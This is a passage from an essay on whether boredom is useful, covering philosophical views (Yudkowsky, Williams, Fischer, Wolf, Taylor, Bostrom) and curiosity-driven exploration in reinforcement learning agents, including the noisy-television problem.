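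This view is based partly on studies of rats. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, fire when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat stops to rest, these cells often fire again in sequence, as though it were running along a route, but about 25 times faster than it could run. Researchers call this replay, and have found something similar in resting people. Replay happens mostly when the rat is still, so it takes time the rat could spend looking for food.

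In the model, replay has a gain and a need, just as exploration does. Replay is worth doing if the expected improvement in later choices, slightly reduced for the delay, is greater than what the agent loses by putting off the reward it could be collecting. Agrawal and colleagues identify fatigue with the situation in which replay is worth doing. They tested the idea on a simulated agent that had to find a reward in a maze. On the first run the agent didn't replay anything, because it hadn't yet learned where the reward was. It then replayed a great deal while it worked out the best route, and stopped once it knew the route well. In a smaller, easier maze it needed less replay.

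On this account, a new inspector should tire quickly because she has a lot to work out, while an experienced one should tire less but get more bored. A quiet rest would help the new inspector, but the experienced one needs an hour at a different job. This explains why offering inspectors a choice between a chair and a different job would distinguish the tired from the bored. The account leaves out sore eyes and aching arms, which Taylor's inspectors may well have had.

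Some evidence fits this account. In a six-hour experiment, people who did hard memory and task-switching exercises became more inclined to take a smaller sum of money soon over a larger one later, while people who did easy versions did not. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign of fatigue, since boredom should have affected the easy group more. In another study, people who rested partway through a long watch-keeping task did better afterwards than those who carried on, and those who switched to another task did better the less it resembled the original. Changing tasks, like resting, can therefore refresh people, so fatigue is harder to tell from boredom in practice than in the equations.

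Other evidence fits the account less well. In one experiment, people reported more fatigue after a boring task than after an effortful one. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire produced this result by treating "fatigued" as the opposite of "energized", or that mind-wandering tired the bored people. They also expect that people with damage to the hippocampus still get tired, although they know of no systematic study. Perhaps other parts of the brain do similar work during rest, or perhaps these patients still feel a need for rest that no longer helps them as much. Nobody had directly tested whether fatigue tracks the value of replay.

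### Hunger for information

Seiler and Dan's comparison of boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite also rests on a theory of information. They start from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a message is. A message that repeats one letter twenty times has low entropy, while one with twenty different letters has high entropy. But how much someone learns from a message also depends on whether she can understand it. She would learn almost nothing from a lecture in a language she doesn't know, even though its sounds would be unpredictable to her.

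This gives Seiler and Dan one explanation for two kinds of boredom. A monotonous task provides little information, and a chaotic one provides a lot that the person can't decode, so in both cases the person takes in little. This also helps explain why the new inspector is bored when she finds her work too hard. There may be plenty to learn from the balls, but she can't take in much of it until she has learned to recognize a crack.

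On their account, boredom depends mainly on how little information a person is getting now, while curiosity depends on a gap in what she knows. She can be curious even when her surroundings give her plenty of information. Curiosity is strongest when she is moderately uncertain, because she has to know enough to have some idea of what is missing.

They expect these tendencies to affect what people know. Someone who is often bored but seldom curious should know a little about many unrelated subjects. Someone who is often curious but seldom bored should know a few subjects thoroughly, and someone who is often both should have wide, well-connected knowledge. As partial support, they cite a study of people browsing an online encyclopedia, in which some jumped between very different articles and others moved among closely related ones. But the jumpers may have been curious about many things rather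 than bored. The study shows only that people browse in different ways, so the predictions about knowledge still need testing.

This account and that of Agrawal and colleagues can make different predictions, for example about a prisoner in a bare cell with nothing else to try. Seiler and Dan would expect him to be very bored because he is getting almost no information. It is less obvious why he should be bored if boredom depends on the value of the alternatives, since he gives up nothing by sitting still. Agrawal and colleagues can reply that people respond to alternatives they know about even when they can't reach them. This seems right about a prisoner who remembers the outside world, and it fits the half-finished Lego puzzle that people were not allowed to touch. But boredom of this kind doesn't measure what he could gain by acting.

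### Whether anyone can do the sum

The arithmetic in the worked example was simple because there were only two jobs and one of them never changed. In real life the inspector could become a packer, move to another town, learn the violin, or do many other things, and each might teach her something relevant to the others. Agrawal and colleagues admit that nobody can compute the exact value of information in most tasks, so if boredom tracks that value at all, it must use some rough shortcut.

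One shortcut from computer science gives every option a bonus that depends on how often the agent has tried it. The bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of trials and n is the number of times the agent has tried that option. If the inspector has spent 96 of the last 100 days at the bench and four in the packing room, the bench gets a bonus of 0.31 and the packing room gets 1.52. The packing room's bonus is larger only because she has spent less time there. Another possible shortcut is to track how fast one is learning.

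A shortcut can go wrong because the bonus for the packing room would be just as large if packing were purely random, or if it were the inspector's last day before retirement and she could no longer use anything she learned. If boredom works like this, it will sometimes be strong when there is nothing to gain by looking elsewhere. An exact theory of the value of information would then explain what boredom is for, but not how well it works.

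It is also hard to say in advance what the alternatives are worth. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, give the example of a memory task in which people watch a series of letters and say whether each matches the one two places back or, in a more effortful version, three places back. If the best alternative is daydreaming, it is presumably worth the same in both versions, so the opportunity cost should be the same too. A supporter of the opportunity cost view can reply that the easier version leaves more room for daydreaming. Otto and colleagues accept that this would work, but they worry that a definition of opportunity cost is too loose if it can fit either result. The same worry applies to boredom unless researchers measure how much people value the alternatives before asking how bored they are.

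The argument also assumes that the world changes or that people don't yet know it. If the packing room had stayed at 0 ever since the inspector tried it, and she knew this, she would give up 1 by looking again and learn nothing. Geana and colleagues say their results would not hold in a fully known world either, though they think people spend much of their lives still learning. This is plausible for most people, but less so for someone who has tried every job in a factory where nothing ever changes. She would probably still get bored, perhaps because of a shortcut based on the assumption that the world is always changing. In that factory, she could stop getting bored without making worse choices.

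Even where looking elsewhere is valuable, the theory doesn't explain why boredom should feel unpleasant before it is time to look. Cohen and Saling argue that people should put all their effort into the best task until another becomes better, and then switch. In the worked example, the inspector's boredom after two days is 0.75, and she does best to ignore it. She needs to track that number so that she notices when it passes 1, but the calculation would come out the same if she tracked it without any unpleasant feeling.

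## The view that a need for novelty is part of a good life

Both views so far value boredom because it is useful, so the ball inspector could do without it wherever it didn't help her. Some philosophers would still hesitate to remove it. They think a person who contentedly does the same thing forever has a worse life than someone who wants something new, even if the contented person never makes a bad choice.

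### Novelty for its own sake

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the most important human qualities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human values, thinks the future would lose most of its value if people lost any one of the three.

Yudkowsky accepts that boredom evolved because it was useful, since a taste for new things made our ancestors explore as well as exploit. But people often want things for their own sake that they evolved to want for another reason. They evolved to enjoy sex because it leads to children, and they still enjoy it when they use birth control. He thinks people also want novelty for its own sake. Someone may spend a winter reading about medieval bridges and not feel she has wasted her time, even if she never uses what she learns.

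Philosophers call something a terminal value if people want it for itself, and an instrumental value if they want it for what it brings. On the mathematical view of boredom, new information has only instrumental value, so it is worth nothing to an inspector who has no more choices to make. Yudkowsky thinks a new insight would still be worth having. He also thinks an ideal decision-maker could explore without boredom, so he is not defending boredom as the best way to explore.

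He considers a thing novel to a person, roughly, if she can learn something from it that her earlier insights did not cover. By this standard, playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever is repetitive, even if the pixels change color slightly each time. He imagines aliens with other standards. Some might be satisfied by the change of color, and their lives would look very repetitive to us. Others might get bored so easily that they would look at one day in one human life and ignore the rest of humanity. We would find their civilization chaotic, since they would never play any game long enough to get good at it.

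Nobody wants novelty in everything, though. People breathe in much the same way all their lives and would not want to get bored with it. Yudkowsky puts breathing among the simple activities that people can't avoid repeating and that make everything else possible. He also exempts very general activities, such as thinking, and commitments, such as caring about conscious beings. Getting bored with a general activity can leave a person worse off. He imagines someone who is discovering the laws of physics, gets bored with changing her beliefs to fit the evidence, and decides to believe whatever she reads on an internet message board instead.

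Yudkowsky thinks repetition should bore us in the activities between these, which include most of the things people choose to do, such as playing games. To show why the very general activities need an exemption, he describes a conscious chess computer. It enjoys every game because each one brings new opponents and new positions. Then it learns to watch its own program running and finds that it has always repeated the same steps, evaluating a position, sorting the possible moves and looking one move further ahead. Yudkowsky slightly fears that the same might happen to him if he ever fully understood intelligence. He answers that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably decide not to be bored by its own basic workings.

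Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay thought a simpler rule would do. One suggested that players don't get bored with making Mario jump because jumping is only a means to something else, or because they do it without thinking. The first explanation can't be right in general, because the ball inspector looks at balls only as a means to her wages and they still bore her. The second fits her case, since she has to pay attention to the balls to inspect them. It would also explain why breathing and the mechanics of thought don't bore us, so Yudkowsky may not need separate exemptions for them.

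On his account, the inspector's work belongs in the middle. After a few weeks it teaches her nothing, so it ought to bore her. He says "ought" because he is asking how boredom should work in the long run. He doesn't claim to describe how human boredom works now, and he expects that the real emotion responds to cruder things, such as surprise and effort.

Experiments on bored people therefore can't do much to confirm or refute his view. His case rests largely on how readers react to the idea of a civilization that plays one game forever. That reaction is hard to interpret because readers who imagine playing the game for a million years probably imagine being bored, while the aliens are not. It takes some effort to remember this when judging whether anything is wrong with the aliens' lives.

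### Whether an endless life would become boring

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that any human being who lived long enough would run out of things to live for. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tested an elixir of life on her. She is now 342 and has stayed at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She says that singing and silence are the same in the end. Bored with everything and indifferent to it, she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

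Williams's argument depends on a distinction between conditional and categorical desires. Someone who expects to go on living will have conditional desires, such as for food, shelter and medicine, but she might have these and still wish she were dead. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see one's children grow up, give a person a reason to go on living, and Elina has lost all of hers.

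He thinks this would happen to anyone, because a person's character limits what she can care about. If her character stays the same, then sooner or later everything that could matter to someone like her will already have happened, and she will be bored. She could avoid this if her character kept changing, but then it is not clear why she should now look forward to the later stages of her life, since the person living them would care about none of the things that make her want to survive.

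John Martin Fischer has disputed the first half of this argument for decades. In a 1994 paper he distinguished pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he has overcome his fear of heights has no reason to prove it again. But people who enjoy good meals, music, sex or prayer want them again after a while, and Fischer sees no reason why they should ever stop wanting them, provided they leave enough time in between. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that strawberries eaten every six months may never be as good as the first time, but need not keep getting worse.

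Fischer also doubts that a person's projects would run out. His article *Life Is Good*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, borrows Kierkegaard's comparison with a farmer who rotates crops. Someone who studied nothing but physics might tire of it, but she could stop for a few days to practice the piano and see friends, then return to it refreshed. This is a reasonable reply for the first few thousand years, and perhaps for much longer. It is less convincing over an infinite time, since crop rotation works forever only if each field recovers fully. If physics interested her slightly less at each return, rotation would delay her boredom without preventing it. Neither Fischer nor Williams can show whether her interest would recover fully each time, because nobody has lived long enough to find out.

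Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, question what kind of boredom Williams has in mind. They distinguish situational boredom, a response to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, which is more lasting and general. This resembles the distinction between state boredom and boredom proneness. Repetition could easily make an immortal bored with one activity, such as opera, but she could then do something else. Williams's argument works only if she becomes bored with everything, and it is not obvious that repetition would cause this. Some people are habitually bored at twenty, before they have repeated much. Bortolotti and Nagasawa conclude that Williams has given no persuasive argument that boredom is unavoidable.

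Fischer thinks an endless life might be worth choosing even if boredom were unavoidable. He compares it to a long flight on which a passenger has forgotten her novel and has only a few crosswords and silly articles. She is bored, but she doesn't wish the plane would explode. He also thinks that animals have no projects but still have pleasant experiences that death would take from them. He admits that boredom could become so extreme that nothing was even mildly amusing, and he would not choose a life like that.

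Fischer also mentions Thomas Nagel's example of a person in good health who can choose every week to live for another week or die painlessly. Fischer says that he would always choose another week, and that this amounts to choosing to live forever. That doesn't seem to follow, because someone who wants another week now can't be sure what she will want in a million years, and she takes no risk by going on if she can change her mind each week. Elina's choice was closer to this weekly choice than to choosing eternity, since each dose lasted three hundred years. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's view that fits these cases better. According to this version, some people with unusual minds might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

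An immortal might also escape the problem by changing herself so that nothing could bore her, but Williams thinks this would be a loss. People are sometimes bored with a painting because they haven't noticed enough about it, but he points out that inattention can also keep them from being bored. Boredom can be something like a perception of how little a person's surroundings have to offer. He thinks an immortal could be content at every moment if she lost her awareness of other times, interests and possibilities, but only because she would be less aware.

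Williams objects that she could not see what her life was like, whereas Yudkowsky would object that it contained nothing new. Williams's objection applies only where there really is something to be bored by. If Fischer is right that the thousandth year of music can be as good as the tenth, a person who still enjoys it isn't failing to notice anything. The objection therefore can't be used to show that repetition makes a life poor.

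### Ends worth having

Williams thought people need a reason to go on living. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Harry Frankfurt asks a related question, which is why they need goals at all. He starts from the familiar distinction between final ends, which people value for their own sake, and means, which get their value from the ends they serve. He then argues that final ends are useful in turn, because they give people something worth doing. A woman who wants to restore an old boat has reason to learn carpentry, look for timber and get up early. If she wanted nothing for its own sake, she would have no reason to do anything.

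Knowt's *Notes on Doing Valuable Time*, a set of study notes on a book about boredom, summarizes Frankfurt's view that final ends give activities a direction, make them seem important and keep the mind lively. Without them, he thought, a person would be indifferent and bored. He considered this boredom worse than uncomfortable, because a deeply bored person pays less and less attention to anything, and the differences between things stop mattering to her. He thought that if this went far enough, she would hardly have a conscious life, and he saw the urge to escape boredom as an urge to keep the mind alive.

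If he is right, an employer who made boredom painless could make the inspector's condition more dangerous. She might no longer mind that her attention was fading, so she would have less reason to do anything about it.

People who have final ends can still be bored. According to the same notes, pursuing an end can be boring if the work is routine, demands too much or fails to hold a person's interest. Fischer gives the example of a dedicated doctor who has to fill in insurance forms. The inspector may likewise be bored for eight and a half hours a day while working to bring up her children, whom she loves. Frankfurt would not call her life empty. He thinks that loving something matters more than what a person loves. The New York Sun's *Contemplating the Philosophy of Love*, a review of one of his later books, quotes him as saying that the function of love for people is "just to make their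 lives meaningful".

Martin Heidegger found something more positive in boredom. In lectures in 1929 and 1930, he described a traveler bored by hours of waiting at a country station, and a guest who enjoys a dinner party but realizes afterwards that she was bored the whole evening. In what he called profound boredom, nothing in particular bores a person, because she has become indifferent to everything, including herself. Heidegger thought that when her usual business no longer matters to her, she can see something she usually overlooks, which is that she is leaving possibilities unused and that it is up to her to take them up.

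IAI's *The Art of Boredom* notes that the German word for boredom, *Langeweile*, means a long while, which suggests time without the desires and hopes that normally structure it. The article also quotes Nietzsche, who thought that inventive people have to put up with boredom before new ideas come. This may be true of some, but a person who is indifferent to everything may also be depressed, in which case her mood distorts her view of what is worth doing. Profound boredom might lead someone to reconsider her life without being a reliable guide to it.

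### Sisyphus made content

So far it has been hard to separate boredom from the things that usually go with it. In *The Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1967) describes a thought experiment that takes the boredom away and leaves everything else as it was. Moncavo (2020) cites a judgment that no other discussion of life's meaning is more widely read among contemporary philosophers.

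In the Greek myth, the gods punish Sisyphus by making him roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor takes this as a perfect picture of a meaningless life, and thinks it is meaningless because nothing comes of the work. It would be just as meaningless if the stone were a pebble, or if Sisyphus had a different stone each time. But if the stones stayed at the top and he built them into a beautiful and lasting temple, his labor would have a point.

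Taylor then supposes that the gods take pity on Sisyphus. They leave his task unchanged, but put a substance in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones. As soon as one stone reaches the top, he is restless to roll up another, and he knows he can do so forever. He would once have welcomed death as an end to his boredom, but now he feels as if he is in heaven.

At first Taylor says that this changes only how Sisyphus sees his life. The work is as pointless as ever, and the desire is irrational. But he then finds that other lives resemble that of Sisyphus. Glowworms in some New Zealand caves lie in the dark for months, catching insects on sticky threads. They turn into winged adults that cannot eat, live for a day or two, lay eggs and die, and their young do the same. People are more aware of their goals, but they too reach one and then pursue another, and their houses and nations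 eventually collapse. So if a life needs a lasting result to have meaning, hardly anyone's life is meaningful.

Taylor also asks whether a lasting result would be worth having. Suppose Sisyphus, who hates rolling stones, finishes his temple and can rest forever. He will have nothing to do but look at it for eternity, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". If anything made the work worth doing, it was wanting to do it. Taylor concludes that the substance in Sisyphus's veins gave him the only kind of meaning anyone could want.

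Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, disagrees. Susan Wolf calls the contented version "Sisyphus Fulfilled" and thinks that something is still missing from his life. It helps to set out Taylor's conclusion as an argument:

1. A life has all the meaning it can have if the person living it wants above all to do what he is doing, and can go on doing it.
2. The contented Sisyphus wants above all to roll stones, and can go on rolling them.
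3. So his life has all the meaning it can have.

Wolf agrees with Taylor that the stone-rolling is futile and that Sisyphus feels fulfilled, but she doesn't think feeling fulfilled is enough for a meaningful life. She thinks the person must also be engaged with something of real worth, and that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Her other examples include a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand and a woman whose life centers on her goldfish. They may be as fulfilled as anyone, but Wolf doesn't think we would want such lives for ourselves or for people we love.

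Wolf also thinks that for worthwhile work to add much meaning to a person's life, they have to care about what makes it worth doing. Suppose Sisyphus unknowingly scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a village. His work is now useful, but he doesn't care about its use, and Wolf thinks it adds little or no meaning to his life. She says much the same of an assembly-line worker who knows that her work is valuable but can take no pride in it.

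Taylor's argument for the first premise does not seem strong enough to refute Wolf. He shows that people's achievements don't last, and that a lasting achievement might be dull to contemplate. But Wolf doesn't say that worthwhile things have to last. A man who looks after a dying friend does something of value, even though the friend will soon die and nobody will remember either of them in a century. Taylor would need to show that the care was worth something only because the man wanted to give it, and his examples of ruined farms and forgotten civilizations don't show this.

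Wolf also makes the stronger claim that the gods may have made Sisyphus worse off. She can think of only two ways anyone could find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either he is deluded and sees something in it that isn't there, or the substance has dulled his mind, so he no longer notices that the work is futile or thinks of anything better. She considers both losses. In the second case, he is much like Williams's immortal who is content because she is less aware.

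Münsterberg's bulb wrapper doesn't seem to have been deluded or slow, and she was probably right that her work varied. Many people solve crosswords while knowing that nothing will come of it. Wolf can answer that they merely enjoy crosswords, as people enjoy a roller coaster, and that a person can be fulfilled only by something they see as worthwhile. This answer preserves her claim but makes it less alarming, because an employer could give workers a taste for their task without making them think it was important, and they might then be neither deluded nor dim.

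The case of Sisyphus gives Yudkowsky only limited support, because most readers are repelled by the futility of the task as well as its repetition. Wolf objects to the futility. Ball inspection is nearly as repetitive as rolling stones, but it has a purpose, since a cracked ball could throw someone off her bicycle. If the inspector cared about that and liked her work, Wolf could allow that it gave her life some meaning, but Yudkowsky would still find it too repetitive.

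Taylor later moved closer to Yudkowsky. Moncavo writes of a "second Taylor", who put creativity at the center of a meaningful life and contrasted it with repetition. On this view, Sisyphus needs to make something new for his life to be meaningful, even if he wants to roll the stone. This gives novelty a larger role than Wolf does, but it sets a very high standard. Most people create little that nobody has created before, and it would be harsh to call their lives meaningless for that reason.

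### People who are happy with repetition

Yudkowsky says that people want novelty for its own sake, which is partly a claim about what people are like. The first commenter on his essay doubted it. This was almost certainly the economist Robin Hanson, who then shared a blog with Yudkowsky, since later commenters called him Robin. He said that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as it keeps bringing them money, sex and status. They may want a new car every year and a promotion every two, but he thought they wanted these as signs of status and didn't expect to learn anything from them.

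Another commenter replied that these people's lives probably vary more than an outsider can see, and that they would find it unbearable if their world became as static as one level of a video game. This is plausible, but it is an awkward defense of Yudkowsky's view. If small variations count as novelty, the bulb wrapper's work gave her enough of it for twelve years, and a need for novelty gives little reason to object to a life of wrapping bulbs. Otherwise, she was content without novelty, and perhaps many others are too.

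A third commenter divided video game players into those who can enjoy Mario Kart thousands of times and those who must have the newest Final Fantasy. Bowling doesn't bore people who like it, even if it looks boring to Yudkowsky. The commenter added that people who want ever more complex entertainment will use more and more energy, while the others are satisfied with what they have. If everyone got an equal share of energy, the Mario Kart players could live much longer on theirs. Pushing them to seek novelty would waste resources and do them no good.

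Philosophy Now gives the examples of jigsaw puzzles and painting by numbers, which involve as much repetition as some factory jobs. People choose these hobbies, though, and can stop when they like. Someone who enjoys an hour of jigsaws on a Sunday might not enjoy ten hours a day. So these hobbies show that repetition needn't be boring, but not that people could do without variety altogether.

Bertrand Russell went further and praised "fruitful monotony" in *The Conquest of Happiness* (1930), a defense that Popova (2015) discusses in *Bertrand Russell on the Vital Role of Boredom*. Russell thought too much excitement wears people out and that children should learn to put up with a fairly monotonous life. He observed that great men have often lived quietly. Kant hardly left Königsberg, and Darwin spent the rest of his life at home after sailing round the world.

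Both men kept to a routine in order to have new thoughts, and they had plenty, so Yudkowsky could cite them in support of his view. But Russell's point also counts against treating boredom as a reason to move on. Someone who changes course whenever she is bored may never stay with anything long enough to learn much from it, and would end up with less of the novelty that Yudkowsky values.

Yudkowsky might say that contented people can still be missing something, as Wolf says about Sisyphus. He would then need to show that a life without novelty is worse even for someone who doesn't want it. His essay mostly supports a different claim, that humans want novelty. That claim gives no reason to change a person who is happy at the bowling alley, but it does give a reason not to remove the desire for novelty from someone who has it and wants to keep it.

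### Feeling bored and leading a boring life

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what people would have left to live for if technology had solved all practical problems. In such a world, machines do everything better than people can, so nobody has to work, and people can redesign their own minds. Boredom seems an obvious threat, but Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from leading a life that is objectively boring.

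The feeling of boredom would be the easier problem, because people who could alter their brains as they liked could make sure that nothing ever bored them. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the remaining worry that people might feel happy and full of meaning, but their feelings might be "objectively wrong and contemptible". They would be like the contented Sisyphus, except that they would have put the substance into their own veins.

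It is hard to say what makes a life objectively boring if it bores nobody. One answer is that some things deserve boredom, as a joke may deserve a laugh it doesn't get, but people disagree about what is boring at least as much as they disagree about what is funny. Another answer is that a boring life lacks a measurable feature such as variety or the chance to learn. It is also unclear who has to find something new for it to count as novel. The Bayesian Investor's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024) reports that Bostrom spends many pages on whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. The reviewer came away convinced that he was confused about the matter.

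If an experience had to be new to the whole world to make a life more interesting, first love would not make anyone's life more interesting, since billions of people have been through it. If it only had to be new to the person, she could make her life more interesting by forgetting past experiences and repeating them. A woman who wiped her memory every evening could watch the same film each night and find it new, but an outsider would see the same evening again and again. Anyone who thinks this woman's life is boring must be judging it as a whole, not by how new each evening is to her.

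Bostrom is fairly optimistic about his solved world. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, lists the things that might make up for a lack of purpose. People could experience great beauty and pleasure, with their minds fully engaged. Machines could set them difficult challenges, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. They could also love and appreciate what is good without having to produce it, and Bostrom suggests that this could be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh these goods against each other, so a reader can't tell how much beauty would make up for an otherwise rather dull life.

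The forum post *against against boredom* considers a simpler objection, that getting rid of boredom would make people feel better without improving their well-being. It also accepts that not knowing why people get bored is a reason to wait before getting rid of boredom, but predicts that people will one day understand the consequences well enough to go ahead. Even if people knew everything about the brain, including what boredom does, they could still disagree about whether a life can be boring when nobody minds.

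In practice, the effect of removing the inspector's boredom depends on what she would have done otherwise. If boredom would have driven her to learn a trade she came to love, an employer who removed it would have deprived her of that, however cheerful she was at the bench. If she would have stayed at the bench anyway, removing it would have spared her years of misery. Williams would say that she had also lost an accurate view of her job, but she might reasonably think the relief was worth that loss.

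## The view that a mind can explore without boredom

On the fourth view, exploration is a practical problem that a mind can solve by calculation, a schedule or curiosity, without the unpleasant feeling of boredom. If an employer removed the inspector's boredom, she might still look for a better trade because she had worked out that it was worth a try, because she tried a new job every spring, or because she was curious about packing. She would miss the better trade only if nothing else led her to look. Much of the evidence comes from computer science, where researchers write programs that have to explore and must build in a mechanism that makes them do so.

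### A machine that only wants paperclips

Yudkowsky values novelty for its own sake, but he thinks boredom is only one way to explore. *In Praise of Boredom* describes a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It uses some of its resources to look for better ways to gather material and make paperclips, and the rest to apply the best methods it has found so far. It searches a lot at first, then less as it finds fewer improvements, and eventually makes paperclips the same way over and over.

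Suppose the machine has 20 days and can make 1,000 paperclips a day. It makes none on a day it spends searching, but the first such day raises its daily output by 200, and each later one raises it by half as much as the one before. The first day of searching gives up 1,000 paperclips and gains 200 on each of the 19 days left, or 3,800. The second gives up 1,200 and gains 1,800. The third would give up 1,300 and gain only 850, so the machine should search for two days and make paperclips for eighteen. If it had 100 days, it should search for four. A real machine would have to estimate these numbers, but it would not need to get bored in order to search.

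Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they age because they have less time left to use what they discover. He also points out that the search and the repetition need not happen in the same mind. The aliens he imagines could play the best video game they know forever while unconscious machines looked for a better one.

Tim Tyler, a commenter on the essay, objects that the paperclip machine is a special case. He argues that it never gets bored because it has run out of things to find. An agent with most of a large space left to search will do badly if it keeps sampling the same part, so an efficient agent will tend to avoid places it has just been. Tyler considers this tendency the main way boredom shows in behavior, and he concludes that boredom is useful to any agent that is still searching, whatever its goals.

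Tyler is right about the behavior. Someone who has lost her keys should not open the same drawer ten times. But she can avoid the drawer because she remembers that it was empty, without being bored with it. Tyler and Yudkowsky partly mean different things by boredom. Tyler means a tendency to avoid wasteful repetition during a search, while Yudkowsky means a desire for novelty that continues after the search has stopped being useful. Tyler can call his tendency boredom, but the name doesn't matter to an employer who wants to spare the inspector an unpleasant feeling.

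### Curiosity and the noisy television

The simplest way to make a program explore is to have it sometimes act at random. Another is to give it a bonus for doing what it has rarely done, like the bonus that favored the packing room because the inspector had spent little time there. This bonus is easy to calculate when the program can count its visits to each place. It is harder when the program's input comes from a camera or a game screen, because exactly the same picture may never appear twice.

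Many researchers therefore use a kind of artificial curiosity. The program learns to predict what it will see after each action, and it gets a reward when its prediction is wrong, so it repeats the actions that led to bad predictions. With repetition, its predictions improve and the reward shrinks, so it goes somewhere else.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained programs on curiosity alone, with no reward for points, in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. One version still scored higher than random play in about three quarters of the Atari games. The programs learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In a few games they did worse than random play because what was hard to predict had little to do with the score.

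The method fails in a more basic way when something is impossible to predict. Suppose a program can visit a corridor or a television that shows random static. It learns something on each visit to the corridor, and its error there halves. At the television it soon learns that each dot is as likely to be black as white. It then has nothing more to learn there, but it still guesses about half the dots wrong.

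| Visit | Corridor: error | Corridor: error removed by learning | Television: error | Television: error removed by learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

A program rewarded for error will visit the corridor once, for a reward of 8. A second visit would bring only 4, so it goes to the television, which brings 6. Because the television's reward never falls, the program watches static forever.

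Burda and colleagues put such a television into a simulated maze of nine rooms and gave the program a button that changed the channel at random. Without the television, curious programs usually learned to reach the goal in the last room every time, while programs rewarded only at the goal never found it. With the television, the curious programs learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

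People rarely have this problem, because static bores them, much as guessing random numbers does. The program does lose interest in whatever it can predict, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the method, described such programs as getting "bored". But they have no way to lose interest in things they will never be able to predict. A defender of boredom would therefore be half right to say that the program watches television because it cannot get bored.

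### Paying for progress

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed to reward the program for getting better at prediction instead of for being wrong:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

In the table, this reward is always zero at the television. In the corridor it is 4, then 2, then 1, so the program stays while it has much to learn and leaves when it could learn more elsewhere. Schmidhuber also wanted programs to learn easy things before hard ones, and this reward encourages that because easy things bring faster progress.

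He tested the idea in a small artificial world with 100 states, whose responses were partly random and partly predictable. The program's errors on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than when it explored at random, because random exploration wasted time where there was nothing to learn.

But progress is hard to measure. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a grid of 900 squares. Half the squares each showed a fixed picture, and the other half showed new static at every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured how badly each program predicted the fixed pictures. A program that moved at random had an average error of 2.3. One that sought out its own errors ended at 7.1, because it had spent nearly all its time in the static. A program that compared its error just before and just after each small piece of learning ended at 2.9, also worse than moving at random.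 A program can't tell much from a single look at a noisy picture about whether its error there will shrink.

The best program ended at 1.9. A second part of it learned how much error would remain at each square however long the program studied it, and the program got a reward only for error above that level. That part had a good estimate for the static after about 400 steps, long before the program had learned the pictures, because learning that something is unpredictable is easier than learning everything that is predictable. Schmidhuber's original program also used a separate part to estimate how reliable its predictions were, which may be why it beat random exploration when the simpler version did not.

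People also seem to monitor how fast they are learning as they explore, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases a similar reward on this finding from neuroscience. So a new inspector might stick with a hard job because she was missing fewer cracks each day, and leave a hopeless one because she was not improving. She could notice whether she was improving without being bored.

### An agent in which known outcomes lose value

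Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) did build something they called boredom into an agent. In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, they compare the agent to a child throwing a ball for a dog. The dog does not know where the child is aiming and has to learn where the ball tends to land. The child gets a reward whenever the dog improves. Once the dog can catch a certain throw every time, that throw brings no reward, and the child tries another.

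The child stands for the part of the program that chooses actions and predicts their results. The dog stands for the part that predicts what will happen without knowing which action was chosen. As this second part learns, familiar outcomes lose their value, and Yu and colleagues call this loss boredom. They argue that a simpler curious agent, which seeks only highly informative outcomes, would treat whatever is novel as "permanently novel" and keep seeking the same few outcomes.

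They tested the agent on a simulated surface where a central point pulled it in and other points pushed it away. The agent explored for 30,000 steps, then kept learning from the data it had gathered. Over 128 runs, its predictions were off by 1.24% on average. An agent rewarded for ordinary learning progress was off by 1.29%. An agent that moved at random tended to be captured by the central point, and was off by 22%. A program that learned from evenly spaced samples of the whole surface, including places the agents could not reach, was off by 0.84%.

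The difference between 1.24% and 1.29% was statistically reliable but tiny, so this kind of boredom added little to a reward for progress. The surface also contained no randomness, so the experiment does not show how the agent would respond to static. The agent's boredom is a number that falls. Yu and colleagues mention, but set aside, the possibility that an agent with nothing left to learn might save energy by doing nothing. Such an agent would look more apathetic than bored. Known outcomes can lose their value without anything else becoming attractive, and the agent explores only because it gets a reward for finding something it can still learn.

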